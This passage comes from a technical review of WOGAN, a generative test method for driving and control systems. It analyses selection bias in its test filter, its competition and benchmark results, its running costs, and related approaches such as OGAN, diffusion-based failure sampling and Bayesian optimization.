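When the analyzer filters a finished generator's tests, both kinds of error persist. An estimate that is too low wastes a run each time a similar test appears, and one that is too high repeatedly rejects similar failing tests. A tester could reduce these errors by retraining the analyzer on new test results. The published evaluation kept the analyzer fixed, so the AFC27 result shows performance without retraining.

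### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

Even an analyzer that is right on average will underestimate the robustness of the tests it selects, because it selects those with the lowest estimates. Suppose ten candidates all have a true robustness of 0.3, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten estimates average about 0.3, but the lowest of them averages about 0.15. The selected test therefore looks about twice as close to failure as the others, even though its true robustness is the same.

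WOGAN's acceptance rule varies the number of draws, which changes the figures somewhat. With exact estimates of 0.3, it would accept a candidate after seven draws. With the same random errors as above, it would stop after an average of 4.7 draws, because one low estimate ends the search. The accepted estimate would average about 0.18.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size when errors and true differences are both normally distributed. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true robustness and *e* that of the errors. For the best of *K* candidates, the average difference between the estimate and the true value is

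(share of the variance due to error) × (spread of the estimates) × κ(*K*) = *e*² / (*s*² + *e*²) × √(*s*² + *e*²) × κ(*K*)

where κ(*K*) is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws. It is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.54 for 10 and 1.77 for 16.

In the example above, *s* is 0 and the selected test's entire apparent advantage comes from estimation error. If the candidates' true robustness also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around a mean of 0.3, the lowest of ten estimates averages 0.08 and the selected test's true robustness averages 0.19, so half of the apparent advantage is real. Halving the errors changes these averages to 0.13 and 0.16.

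So the filter is still useful with noisy estimates, since a test at 0.19 is clearly better than a typical one at 0.30, but the noise limits how much each additional candidate helps. An error of 0.1 is also small compared with OGAN's measurements. The mean absolute error of 0.13 on AT1 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.16 if the errors were normal and centered on zero.

However, a real analyzer's errors are not independent, because similar tests tend to get similar errors. An error shared by all the candidates doesn't affect their order, so errors do less harm than the formula suggests when the generator's tests are much alike. But if the analyzer underestimates a whole region of the input space, the filter will favor that region every time the generator produces a test from it. The resulting runs gradually correct the analyzer during training, but not once the filter is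 finished.

Developers of language models face the same problem in best-of-n selection, where a learned reward model scores *n* answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that under common conditions the true quality of the selected answer changes direction at most once as *n* grows, so developers can tune *n* against true scores and stop at the peak. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, find that quality can decline only if the answers with the very highest scores are worse than those with slightly lower ones. When the reward model's errors are largest for poor answers, selection can do worse than picking at random. This seems to be uncommon, as they found that the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average in only six of 65 combinations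 of a task and a reward model, all in code generation. Accuracy in ranking answers across the whole range predicted such problems about as well as their measure of the top scores did, so an overall ranking test may be more informative than their argument about the highest scores suggests. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n but can be worse than a less accurate one for training a model, a distinction that resembles the one between WOGAN's two uses of the analyzer.

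WOGAN runs every test it selects, which gives it an advantage over systems that rely on the learned score alone. The winner's curse can make WOGAN waste runs but can't make it falsely report a failure.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues for using pessimistic selection in best-of-n, which means lowering scores that may be too high. A pessimistic test filter would raise the estimated robustness of candidates that the analyzer is unsure about. This could save runs if the analyzer's main error is estimating robustness too low. On AFC27 it could make results worse, because failing tests are rare in the training data and a cautious filter would probably reject even more of them.

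A simpler safeguard is to run part of the final sample without the filter. On AFC27, 96% of samples of 1,500 unfiltered tests contained a failure. At that rate, at least 80% of samples of 750 unfiltered tests would contain one, nearly twice the rate for fully filtered samples. The tester could still use the filter for the other 750 runs.

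## What the method finds on benchmarks and in competitions

Researchers have used two ways to count the failures that WOGAN finds. In the first road experiment and in the testing competitions, they counted every failing test that WOGAN ran while it was still learning. In the 2024 evaluation, they counted only failures among new tests from generators that had finished training, which leaves out the tests used for training.

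### The first road experiment

In 2022, Peltomäki and colleagues compared three methods of generating roads that make BeamNG.tech's built-in driver leave its lane: WOGAN, random generation, and Frenetic, a genetic algorithm that had been among the best entries in the previous year's road-testing competition. They ran each method 20 times for two hours. Unlike WOGAN, Frenetic has rules for getting more failures from a failing road by mirroring it, reversing it or swapping its two halves.

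| Average per two-hour run | Random roads | WOGAN | Frenetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads driven | 337.7 | 253.8 | 201.3 |
| Failing roads | 8.7 | 31.3 | 21.5 |
| Share of roads that fail | 2.6% | 12.3% | 10.7% |
| Diversity of the failing roads | 16.4 | 11.5 | 16.9 |

WOGAN found 3.6 times as many failures as random search, even though its two hours included generating 60 random roads and all its training. It also found more failures than Frenetic (p = 0.02), in large part because its roads were shorter. Frenetic built roads from about 20 points and WOGAN from six, so Frenetic's roads took longer to drive and it tested fewer of them. About the same share of each tool's roads caused failures. Peltomäki and colleagues had also modified Frenetic to work with a newer simulator, and they warn that the modified version's results are not comparable with those of the original.

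The diversity score is the median distance between pairs of failing roads, with each road described by its changes of direction. Frenetic's longer roads are bound to score well on this. Random search is a fairer comparison because its roads had six points, like WOGAN's, and WOGAN scored 30% lower than random search. But the median doesn't measure how many kinds of failure a set covers. A set of 31 failing roads can include many near-copies and still cover more kinds of failure than a set of nine.

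### The self-driving competitions

A yearly workshop on search-based software testing runs a contest in which the organizers, not the developers, run the tools. WOGAN entered in 2022 and 2023, each time competing against five other tools to make two drivers fail. One was BeamNG.AI, the simulator's built-in driver, which knows the shape of the whole road in advance. The other was DAVE-2, a neural network that steers by camera images. A driver failed if too much of the car left the lane. The limit was 85% for BeamNG.AI and 10% for DAVE-2, which drove more slowly.

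| Contest | Driver | Failures per run, WOGAN | Failures per run, best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | BeamNG.AI | 330.3 | 90.4 (AmbieGen) |
| 2022 | DAVE-2 | 3.1 | 15.3 (AmbieGen) |
| 2023 | BeamNG.AI | 22.8 | 43.3 (CRAG) |
| 2023 | DAVE-2 | 0.4 | 6.0 (CRAG) |

WOGAN came second in 2022, behind AmbieGen, the tool whose simplified car later became a benchmark. The organizers' report, *SBST Tool Competition 2022* (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022), states that each tool had one hour to generate roads and two hours of simulated time to drive them. This favored short roads. WOGAN drove 1,146 valid roads per run, at about six simulated seconds each, and AmbieGen drove 495. About 29% of WOGAN's valid roads failed, compared with 18% of AmbieGen's, so WOGAN also found more failures per road, but its lead was much smaller than the failure counts suggest. The use of simulated time also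 helps explain why WOGAN found ten times as many failures in the competition as in the first experiment, where each road took about 28 seconds of real time.

Many of the 330 failures were alike. The organizers placed each failure on a 10-by-10 grid according to how many compass directions the road covered near the failure and how much the steering varied. AmbieGen covered about 58% of the cells that at least one tool reached, and WOGAN covered about 46%. WOGAN's developers assumed that rotating a road would not count as diversity, so they started every road northward, which put WOGAN at a disadvantage.

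WOGAN's second place also depended on the scoring formula, which weighted diversity at 60%, test generation speed at 20% and the share of valid roads at 20%. WOGAN used about 3% of its generation hour and earned 0.148 points for speed with each driver, while no other tool earned more than 0.001. Without the speed points, it would have finished behind FreneticV, a descendant of Frenetic. WOGAN lost points because more than half of its roads were invalid. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022), in *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition*, object that WOGAN could have checked its roads before submitting them, since the contest supplied a fast validity checker. Even with full marks for validity, WOGAN would have finished behind FreneticV if speed had not counted.

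Peltomäki and colleagues attribute WOGAN's weak result on DAVE-2 to the score, which measures how much of the car leaves the lane. On most random roads, hardly any of the car leaves the lane under DAVE-2, so nearly all the early tests get almost the same score and the networks have little to learn from. The researchers suggested measuring the distance from the car's center to the edges of the lane, which varies even when the whole car is inside. They had also tuned WOGAN mainly on BeamNG.AI.

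*WOGAN at the SBFT 2023 Tool Competition* (2023) follows this suggestion. It describes a new score that combines the share of the car outside the lane with the car's distance from the lane's center, and it adds rotated roads for more variety. These changes didn't solve the problem, as WOGAN averaged 0.4 failures per run on DAVE-2, or two failures in five three-hour runs.

On BeamNG.AI the method did worse than the year before. The share of its valid roads that failed fell from 29% to about 6%, while 16% of CRAG's failed. The organizers' switch to measuring the budget in real time doesn't explain this drop, but they also used a newer version of the simulator, which may have been harder to make fail.

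WOGAN still finished third. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, the organizers (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) attribute this mainly to a good performance on DAVE-2, which is hard to believe given 0.4 failures per run. The two column headings in the report's final table are probably swapped, because the diversity scores match the failure counts only if the headings are reversed. The swap wouldn't affect the ranking, which uses the sum of both columns. WOGAN's total was 0.070, just ahead of fourth-placed EvoMBT's 0.062 and far behind CRAG's 0.222. Peltomäki was one of the four organizers, so this contest was less independent of WOGAN's developers than the 2022 contest.

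WOGAN was not among the three entries in the 2024 self-driving contest. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) reports that CRAG won again.

### The drone competition

The group instead entered a new contest for testing drones and won it. The system under test was PX4, an open-source autopilot that uses a camera to avoid obstacles. Each tool could place up to four boxes along the drone's route and run 200 simulations for each of six flight plans. A test failed if the drone crashed into a box or came within 1.5 meters of one.

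*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) gives WOGAN-UAV 53.69 points and the runner-up, TUMB, 52.00. TUMB, which places obstacles one at a time with a tree search, reported more failing tests on every flight plan, 707 in total compared with WOGAN-UAV's 414. WOGAN-UAV won because the organizers also scored quality. They reran up to 20 tests from each set, five times each, and gave more points the closer the drone came to an obstacle. They also favored tests with few obstacles and short flights, and deducted points for tests that produced nearly the same flight.

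WOGAN-UAV had the best score on three flight plans and TUMB on two, but the overall result depended on a single plan, where WOGAN-UAV scored 12.55 and TUMB only 0.12. On the other five combined, TUMB led by about 52 to 41. Since each tool produced only one set of tests per flight plan, repeating the contest could easily have reversed the order.

Still, the drone result supports the claim that WOGAN works on new systems with little adaptation. The distance to the nearest obstacle also changes gradually as a box moves, so the analyzer can learn more from it than from DAVE-2's score. Later editions allow fewer comparisons between tools. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 UAV Testing Track* (2025) reports that only two tools entered the second one.

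### Finished generators against random tests

The 2024 evaluation by Peltomäki and Porres covers more systems than the competitions do. The table compares filtered samples from the finished generators (50 per benchmark, or 20 for BeamNG) with random samples. Each sample contains 1,500 tests, or 300 for roads.

| Benchmark | Falsification rate, random | Falsification rate, WOGAN | Failing clusters, random | Failing clusters, WOGAN |
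|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFC27 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| AT1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AT6, limit 35 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4.2 | 451.4 |
| AT6, limit 50 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 135.1 |
| AT6, limit 65 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 149.3 |
| CC3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 57.6 | 100.7 |
| CC4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| F16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| NN0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 11.0 | 25.8 |
| NN0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
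| AmbieGen, 5 curvatures | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| AmbieGen, 7 curvatures | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| AmbieGen, 9 curvatures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| BeamNG, 5 curvatures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| BeamNG, 7 curvatures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| BeamNG, 9 curvatures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.0 | 14.3 |

The last two columns give the published falsification diversity values, which appear to be average numbers of failing clusters per sample.

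The biggest gain is on AT6 with a limit of 35, where WOGAN's samples contain 451 failing clusters, 107 times as many as random samples. Nearly every test for this benchmark forms its own cluster, so roughly 451 tests fail, or 30% of the sample, compared with 0.3% for random testing. Several clusters can reflect the same fault, because a difference in a single five-second step can put two throttle signals in separate clusters even if the car fails for the same reason both times.

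On the BeamNG roads, every sample from every method contained a failure, so the falsification rate doesn't distinguish the methods. The number of clusters rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Road clusters are much broader than signal clusters (300 random roads with five curvatures form only about 50 clusters), and one cluster may contain many failing roads. WOGAN's roads were considerably harder. With five curvatures, a quarter of them forced at least 67% of the car out of its lane, while the same share of random roads forced out at least 34%.

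WOGAN did clearly worse than random testing on AFC27, where the filter discarded failures that the generator had produced. It found no failures on F16, but random testing found any in only three of 50 samples, so the difference could be due to chance.

WOGAN almost never found failures on AT1, CC4, F16 and NN0.04, the four benchmarks on which random testing also found few or none. On AT1, 50 generators produced 75,000 tests without a failure. These tests were still far better than random ones by the quantile scores. A quarter of them brought the car's speed to about 108 or more, but none reached 120. On NN0.04, a quarter of the tests scored 0.147 or less, compared with 0.219 for random tests, but only one sample in 50 contained a failure.

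WOGAN made failures much more common where random tests already found some, and on the simplest AmbieGen roads it raised the falsification rate from 0.22 to 0.88. But these results give little reason to expect it to find a failure that thousands of random tests have missed, which is a serious limitation for a tester with a well-built system. A generator that imitates the best tests so far may not produce the extreme inputs that some failures need, such as full throttle held for most of a test.

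### Against the ARCH-COMP tools

Other tools did break those four requirements. Peltomäki and Porres compare WOGAN's falsification rates with results from the 2023 edition of ARCH-COMP:

| Benchmark | WOGAN | Competition tools, lowest to highest | Tools with a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFC27 | 0.42 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 5 |
| AT1 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 7 |
| AT6, limit 35 | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 5 |
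| AT6, limit 50 | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 5 |
| AT6, limit 65 | 1.00 | 0.10 to 1.00 | 7 |
| CC3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| CC4 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.90 | 5 |
| F16 | 0.00 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 2 |
| NN0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| NN0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 3 |

On AT1, five of the seven tools found a failure in at least eight of ten attempts. On CC4, the tool FORESEE succeeded in nine of ten attempts, and no other tool succeeded more than once.

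On the competition's task of finding one failure, WOGAN matched the best tools on five of the ten benchmarks, but on those five, 1,500 random tests also found a failure at least 74% of the time. On the other five, at least one competition tool did better, usually by a wide margin. For this task, the table therefore doesn't support Peltomäki and Porres's conclusion that WOGAN is on par with the best falsification tools.

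The budgets weren't equal either, because WOGAN's 1,500 training runs came on top of the competition's limit of 1,500. The comparison also puts WOGAN at a disadvantage in one respect, because it ignores any failures found during training, which a tester would keep. The 2024 paper doesn't report how often WOGAN's first 1,500 runs contained a failure or how many runs it took to find the first one, and a proper comparison would need both.

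Each tool had only ten attempts in the competition. A tool that succeeds in all ten could have a true success rate as low as about 0.7, so the small differences on AT6 are weak evidence that one tool is better than another. WOGAN's single success in 50 samples on NN0.04 is also compatible with the weakest competition tool's one success in ten attempts. The losses on AT1 and AFC27 are too large to be explained by the small number of attempts.

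The group's own entry in the 2023 competition was OGAN, which did better than WOGAN on AT1, AFC27, F16 and NN0.04. Neither Peltomäki nor Porres co-wrote the 2025 falsification report listed in EasyChair's *ARCH25* (2025), so the group probably didn't take part that year. Porres returned in 2026 with the language-model tool GLLMPro.

### Running costs

WOGAN adds little to testing time unless the system simulates very quickly or many candidates are invalid. The table shows average times from the 2024 evaluation in seconds, except in the last column.

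| Benchmark | Proposing a test | One round of training | Running a test | Whole training experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFC27 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 1.8 | 45 minutes |
| AT1 | 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.3 | 8 minutes |
| CC3 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 1.0 | 24 minutes |
| F16 | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.1 | 2 minutes |
| AmbieGen, 5 curvatures | 0.012 | 0.072 | Under 0.05 | 26 seconds |
| BeamNG, 5 curvatures | 2.7 | 0.017 | 28.1 | 3.9 hours |
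| BeamNG, 9 curvatures | 9.0 | 0.017 | 31.6 | 3.3 hours |

Each round of training took less than 0.08 seconds on every benchmark. Peltomäki and Porres estimate the total time as the number of tests multiplied by the time to run one, and find that this works for any system that takes at least a tenth of a second to simulate. They used only small networks, and larger ones would take longer to train.

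Invalid roads are the main source of extra running time. After training, WOGAN took 3 to 11 seconds to find a valid BeamNG road, while random sampling took about a second or less. For roads with nine curvatures, WOGAN's search took more than a quarter of the total time.

### When the method pays

For a very fast system, random testing can be better. It took about 29 seconds to train a generator on the simplest AmbieGen roads and draw a sample of 300 tests, and the sample contained a failure 88% of the time. In 29 seconds, random testing could try about 9,700 roads, or 32 samples of 300. If each of these samples has a 22% chance of containing a failure, the chance of finding at least one failure is over 99.9%.

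For slower systems, whether WOGAN is worth training depends on how many failures the tester wants. On AT6 with a limit of 35, random testing finds a failure about once in 360 runs, and a trained WOGAN generator finds one about once in 3.3. Training takes 1,500 runs, so WOGAN needs fewer runs in total from the fifth failure onward. That threshold is the second failure with a limit of 50 and the third with a limit of 65. On CC3, where random tests fail fairly often, it is about 135 failures. Counting the failures found during training would lower all these thresholds.

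The same calculation is less favorable to WOGAN for the BeamNG roads. With nine curvatures, a trained generator takes about 14 minutes to find each cluster of failing roads, and random testing takes about 23. At these rates, WOGAN needs to find about 21 clusters to make up for 3.3 hours of training, but its samples of 300 roads contained only 14 on average. New clusters also become harder to find as a sample grows, so the break-even point is uncertain. The comparison is more favorable to WOGAN if the tester keeps the failures found during training. This was the case in the first road experiment, where WOGAN was well ahead of random search after two hours.

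Peltomäki and Porres also suggest reusing a generator, which could make WOGAN worthwhile even when a single round of testing wouldn't justify the training. A team could train the generator in simulation and then use it to choose tests for the physical system, or retrain it after a software update instead of training a new one. The 2024 evaluation includes no experiment on reuse.

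## Other ways to steer a generator with a robustness score

WOGAN uses measured scores to choose which tests its generator imitates, and estimated scores to choose which candidates to run. Other designs put the score to different uses:

| Design | What proposes the tests | What the score does | Tests run per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOGAN | A generator that imitates earlier tests | Selects the tests to imitate and, as an estimate, the candidates to run | 300 or 1,500 |
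| OGAN | A generator trained against a robustness estimator | Trains the estimator, whose slope adjusts the generator | Up to 300 or 1,500 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | A generator that takes a desired robustness as an input | Labels the training data and sets a cutoff for it | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Surrogate search | An optimizer that searches a learned model | Trains or checks the learned model | Up to 300 or 1,500 |
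| Language-model falsifier | A general-purpose language model | Appears in the prompt next to earlier tests | Up to 100 |

### OGAN follows the estimator's slope

OGAN has no critic. In each round it trains a robustness estimator *D*, which does the job of WOGAN's analyzer, on all the tests run so far. It then freezes the estimator's weights and trains the generator *G* to minimize

average of *L*(*D*(*G*(*z*)), 0)

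over batches of 32 random inputs *z*. *L* is the stretched loss that WOGAN's analyzer also uses, and the target is 0 for every test. The generator therefore does best when the estimator predicts failure for everything it produces.

The training signal passes through the estimator by the chain rule. For a generated test *x* = *G*(*z*) and one of the generator's weights *w*,

∂*L*/∂*w* = *L*′(*D*(*x*)) · ∇*D*(*x*) · ∂*G*(*z*)/∂*w*

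The middle factor is the estimator's slope, which shows how the estimate would change if each number in the test changed slightly. Suppose a throttle setting of 80 gets an estimate of 0.30 and the estimate falls as the throttle rises. Training then pushes the generator toward higher settings, even if no earlier test used them. WOGAN's critic would only pull the generator toward tests already in the training data. OGAN requires an estimator with a usable slope, such as a neural network, whereas WOGAN could filter with any regression method.

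OGAN's loss doesn't reward variety. If the estimator's lowest value lies at a single test, a generator that returns that test for every *z* has the lowest possible loss. Peltomäki and Porres say that the long training in each round overfits the generator to the estimator to some degree, so its tests are quite similar to each other. OGAN also filters its candidates, but the filter can't help much when the candidates are nearly identical.

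Similar tests are good enough for finding one failure. If the chosen test makes the system fail, the search is over. If it doesn't, the estimator's robustness estimate for that test was too low, and training on the result raises it. The next round's generator starts from new random weights and is trained to produce tests with the lowest updated estimates. OGAN can therefore try different kinds of tests over many rounds, even though each generator produces only one kind.

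AT1, the transmission's speed limit, suits this approach because the estimator only has to learn that more throttle and less brake mean more speed. Following its slope then leads toward full throttle. WOGAN has few such tests to learn from, because a random test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping the throttle above 90 for the first 20 seconds. OGAN broke AT1 in 82% of 50 attempts of up to 300 runs each. The successful attempts took 119 runs on average, of which 75 were random and about 44 were generated tests.

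WOGAN's finished generators produced 75,000 tests for AT1, none of which caused a failure. OGAN's rate includes failures found during training and WOGAN's doesn't, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Following the slope works less well when failure requires holding a value in a narrow range instead of pushing it to an extreme. On ATX2, where the car's speed has to stay in such a range, OGAN succeeded in 48% of attempts, while the tools Breach and FalStar succeeded every time with the same limit of 300 runs. FalStar builds its input during the simulation, so it can react to the car's speed. Breach can't do this and trains no model, but its evolutionary search on the measured scores still did better than OGAN's two networks on this requirement.

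### Several requirements and one budget

Most systems have to meet several requirements, and a single run gives a score for each. The simplest approach is to join them with "and" and keep only the lowest score, but that discards information. In their 2022 paper, Peltomäki and Porres compared three versions of OGAN for this problem:

- **Single pair:** one generator and one estimator, trained on the lowest score.
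- **All pairs:** a generator and an estimator for each requirement, all retrained every round. Each generator proposes a candidate, and the one with the lowest estimate competes against the rising threshold.
- **Bandit:** the same pairs, but after a warm-up period the algorithm trains and samples only one pair per round.

The bandit version takes its name from a problem in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. After each run, the requirement with the lowest measured robustness gets a point, whichever generator proposed the test. The algorithm then picks each pair with a probability equal to its requirement's share of the points. If three requirements have 12, 6 and 2 points, it picks their pairs 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

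The artificial test problem has three formulas that each take the same three numbers between −15 and 15, and it requires all the results to stay above 0. Two never go below 5. The third falls to −3 at (7, 7, 7) and is negative only close to that point, in about 0.07% of the input space. Eighty random tests would have about a 6% chance of finding that region. With 80 runs per attempt, 20 of them random, the single pair succeeded in 32% of 50 attempts, all pairs in 78% and the bandit in 92%.

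The single pair does poorly because the lowest score can steer the search to the wrong place. Near (4.7, 4.7, 4.7), the first formula is at its minimum of 5 and the third is at about 14. The single pair uses only the 5, which seems close to failure but can't get any lower. A separate estimator for the third formula can learn that the formula's value falls toward (7, 7, 7).

The bandit's lead over all pairs is only borderline significant (p = 0.05), though it also saves training time. The problem also suits the bandit because only one requirement can fail. The point system could work poorly when requirements have scores on different scales. A requirement like CC4, whose scores are always close to 0, would collect most of the points even if no test ever broke it.

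Peltomäki and Porres also tried the single pair on all three AT6 requirements together. It found a failure in every attempt, after an average of 22.8 runs, 20 of which were random. The published average for a rival method was 68.7. They attribute this result to a lucky starting point. A barely trained generator produces settings near the middle of each range, which gives a nearly constant throttle, and constant inputs easily break these requirements.

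### Diffusion models that run every sample

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, do without an estimator. Their method, DiFS, generates disturbances such as sensor errors or gusts of torque. Each disturbance *x* has a natural probability density *p*(*x*), with small errors usually more likely than large ones. The aim is to sample failures in proportion to how likely they are:

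*p*\*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) if *x* causes a failure, and 0 otherwise

WOGAN's ideal generator would instead spread its tests evenly over all failures, so a rare combination of inputs that causes a failure would come up as often as a common one.

To train a diffusion model, an algorithm adds Gaussian noise to examples in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse each step. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and runs the steps backward. The network in DiFS also takes a robustness value as input and trains on disturbances labeled with their measured robustness, so a tester can request a disturbance with a particular robustness.

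The training loop works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 disturbances from their natural distribution, simulate them all and train the model on the results.
2. Set a threshold at the robustness that the lowest half of the samples stay at or below (the lowest 30% for the hardest problem).
3. Request 10,000 new disturbances, with desired robustness values spread evenly between failure and the threshold.
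4. Simulate them all, add them to the data and compute a new threshold from this batch.
5. Train the model on all the data at or below the previous threshold.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

Suppose a robustness of 0 means failure and the first threshold is 4. The model then gets requests for tests with robustness between 0 and 4, including some values lower than any in its training data. The tests it generates will often miss the requested value, but if half of them score 2.5 or less, the threshold drops to 2.5. The loop stops when at least half of a batch fails. Like WOGAN's sampler, this method trains on the tests closer to failure and becomes stricter as the results improve.

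DiFS is faster when it takes the desired robustness as an input. On a two-dimensional toy problem, it needed four rounds on average with this input and eight without it, and 90% of its samples were failures, compared with 83% without the input.

Delecki and colleagues could check whether the generator misses whole families of failures, which was not possible in the WOGAN evaluation. They ran random simulations until they had 1,000 real failures for each problem, which took two billion simulations for the lunar lander. Coverage is the share of these failures that have at least one generated sample nearby.

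| Problem | Numbers per test | Natural failures per million | DiFS samples that fail | Coverage, DiFS | Coverage, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 2 | 3.5 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 210 | 80% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Car at an intersection | 96 | 200 | 57% | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 0.56 | 67% | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 100 | 69% | 0.98 | 0.34 |

The F-16 problem is harder in one respect than the competition's F16 benchmark, where a test consists of three starting angles. In the F-16 problem, a test consists of errors in six sensor readings at 200 moments.

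One of the two baselines was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution (here a mixture of two Gaussians) to the best samples. The other, adaptive stress testing, trains an agent by reinforcement learning to cause a failure. On the lunar lander, 91% of the agent's tests failed, a higher share than for DiFS, but they covered only 3% of the known failures. OGAN also gets a high failure rate but low coverage when it converges on one kind of test.

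DiFS has no estimator, so it can't wrongly discard a failing test as WOGAN's filter did in fuel control. But it needs 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per problem, 33 to 67 times WOGAN's larger budget. At 30 seconds per drive in BeamNG.tech, 100,000 simulations would take about 35 days on one machine. A filter like WOGAN's would reduce the number of simulations, but it would favor the disturbances with the lowest estimated robustness, so the samples would no longer reflect how likely each failure is.

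### When one kind of failure takes over the data

DiFS assumes that every simulation starts from the same situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption for a car that crosses a four-way intersection while another car approaches. Its network also takes the cars' initial relative position and velocity as input, so a tester can choose a traffic situation and request sensor errors that would cause a collision.

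| Other car comes from | Collisions per million with random errors | Diffusion samples that collide | Cross-entropy samples that collide | Coverage, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 |
| West | 22 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 |
| East | 92 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 |

The model trained for a car coming from the south made collisions about 150,000 times as common as random errors did, but the model for the north made them only six times as common. Training kept roughly the best tenth of each batch, so the threshold could reach the level of a collision only if a tenth of the samples collided. Judging by the final rates, only the south model produced that many collisions. Training of the other three models probably stopped because their thresholds had stopped falling.

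Training took 16 to 90 hours per direction on one graphics card. The paper reports 256 samples per round, which would mean only about 1,500 simulations for the south model. DiFS uses 10,000 per round, so 256 may instead be the size of the batches used to update the network.

The four directions have separate models because a single model overlooked some of them. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first tried a single model, according to a follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, but failures from the north soon dominated its training data and it overlooked the other directions. If all four directions were equally common, the collision rates above imply that about 87% of the collisions produced by random errors would come from the north and 0.2% from the south. This kind of imbalance matters for WOGAN as well.

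WOGAN's sampler can have the same problem. Training a separate generator for each part of the input space would help, but the tester would have to know in advance how to divide the space, and each generator would need its own execution budget.

The follow-up also uses the failures while the car is driving. The original model takes 1,000 denoising steps, or 25 seconds per 1,000 samples, while a compressed version takes one step and 0.28 seconds. In the north, the compressed version had lower coverage than the original (0.20 versus 0.90), even though a larger share of its samples collided (2.3% versus 0.5%).

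At each moment, the car's planner draws 200 sequences of sensor errors, simulates them, keeps the 40 that come closest to a collision and plans a path to avoid those outcomes. The simulation does the filtering, so the planner doesn't need an analyzer. In 130,000 simulated drives each, the standard controller had 29 collisions and the new planner had 11. But both failed to reach their destination in time in more than 85% of drives, so the new planner is not yet ready for practical use.

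### Searching the learned model directly

A tester whose learned model takes little compute to run doesn't need a generator, because an ordinary optimizer can search the model for a failing test. The tool ARIsTEO, for example, fits a simple model of the system, uses an existing falsification tool to search that model for a violation, and runs the resulting test on the real system. If the real system passes, ARIsTEO refines the model with the new data and searches again.

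Bayesian optimization usually learns robustness with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate μ and its uncertainty σ for every test. Many versions run the test with the highest expected improvement over the lowest robustness so far, ρ\*:

EI = (ρ\* − μ) · Φ(*u*) + σ · φ(*u*), where *u* = (ρ\* − μ)/σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. Suppose the best robustness so far is 0.20. Test A has an estimate of 0.18 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and test B has an estimate of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.15. The expected improvement is 0.020 for A and 0.023 for B, so Bayesian optimization runs B, while WOGAN's filter would prefer A. Bayesian optimization can correct estimates that are too high because it can run tests that look safe in parts of the input space where the model's estimates are uncertain. WOGAN can do this only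 through random exploration.

minBO, the competing method that averaged 68.7 runs on AT6, is of this type. It fits a Gaussian process to each requirement and runs the candidate with the highest expected improvement for any of them. The version of OGAN with a generator for each requirement uses the same idea.

Peltomäki and Porres compare OGAN with both kinds of search, using results from the 2023 ARCH-COMP competition. The table shows the share of ten attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of runs in successful attempts. Ψ-TaLiRo is the entry that used Bayesian optimization.

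| Requirement | OGAN | ARIsTEO | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFC27 | 1.00 (69) | 1.00 (9) | 1.00 (113) |
| AT1 | 1.00 (186) | 0.00 | 1.00 (105) |
| AT6, limit 35 | 1.00 (74) | 1.00 (242) | 0.90 (255) |
| AT6, limit 50 | 1.00 (128) | 1.00 (412) | 0.90 (580) |
| CC3 | 1.00 (20) | 1.00 (13) | 1.00 (12) |
| CC4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 (1,248) |

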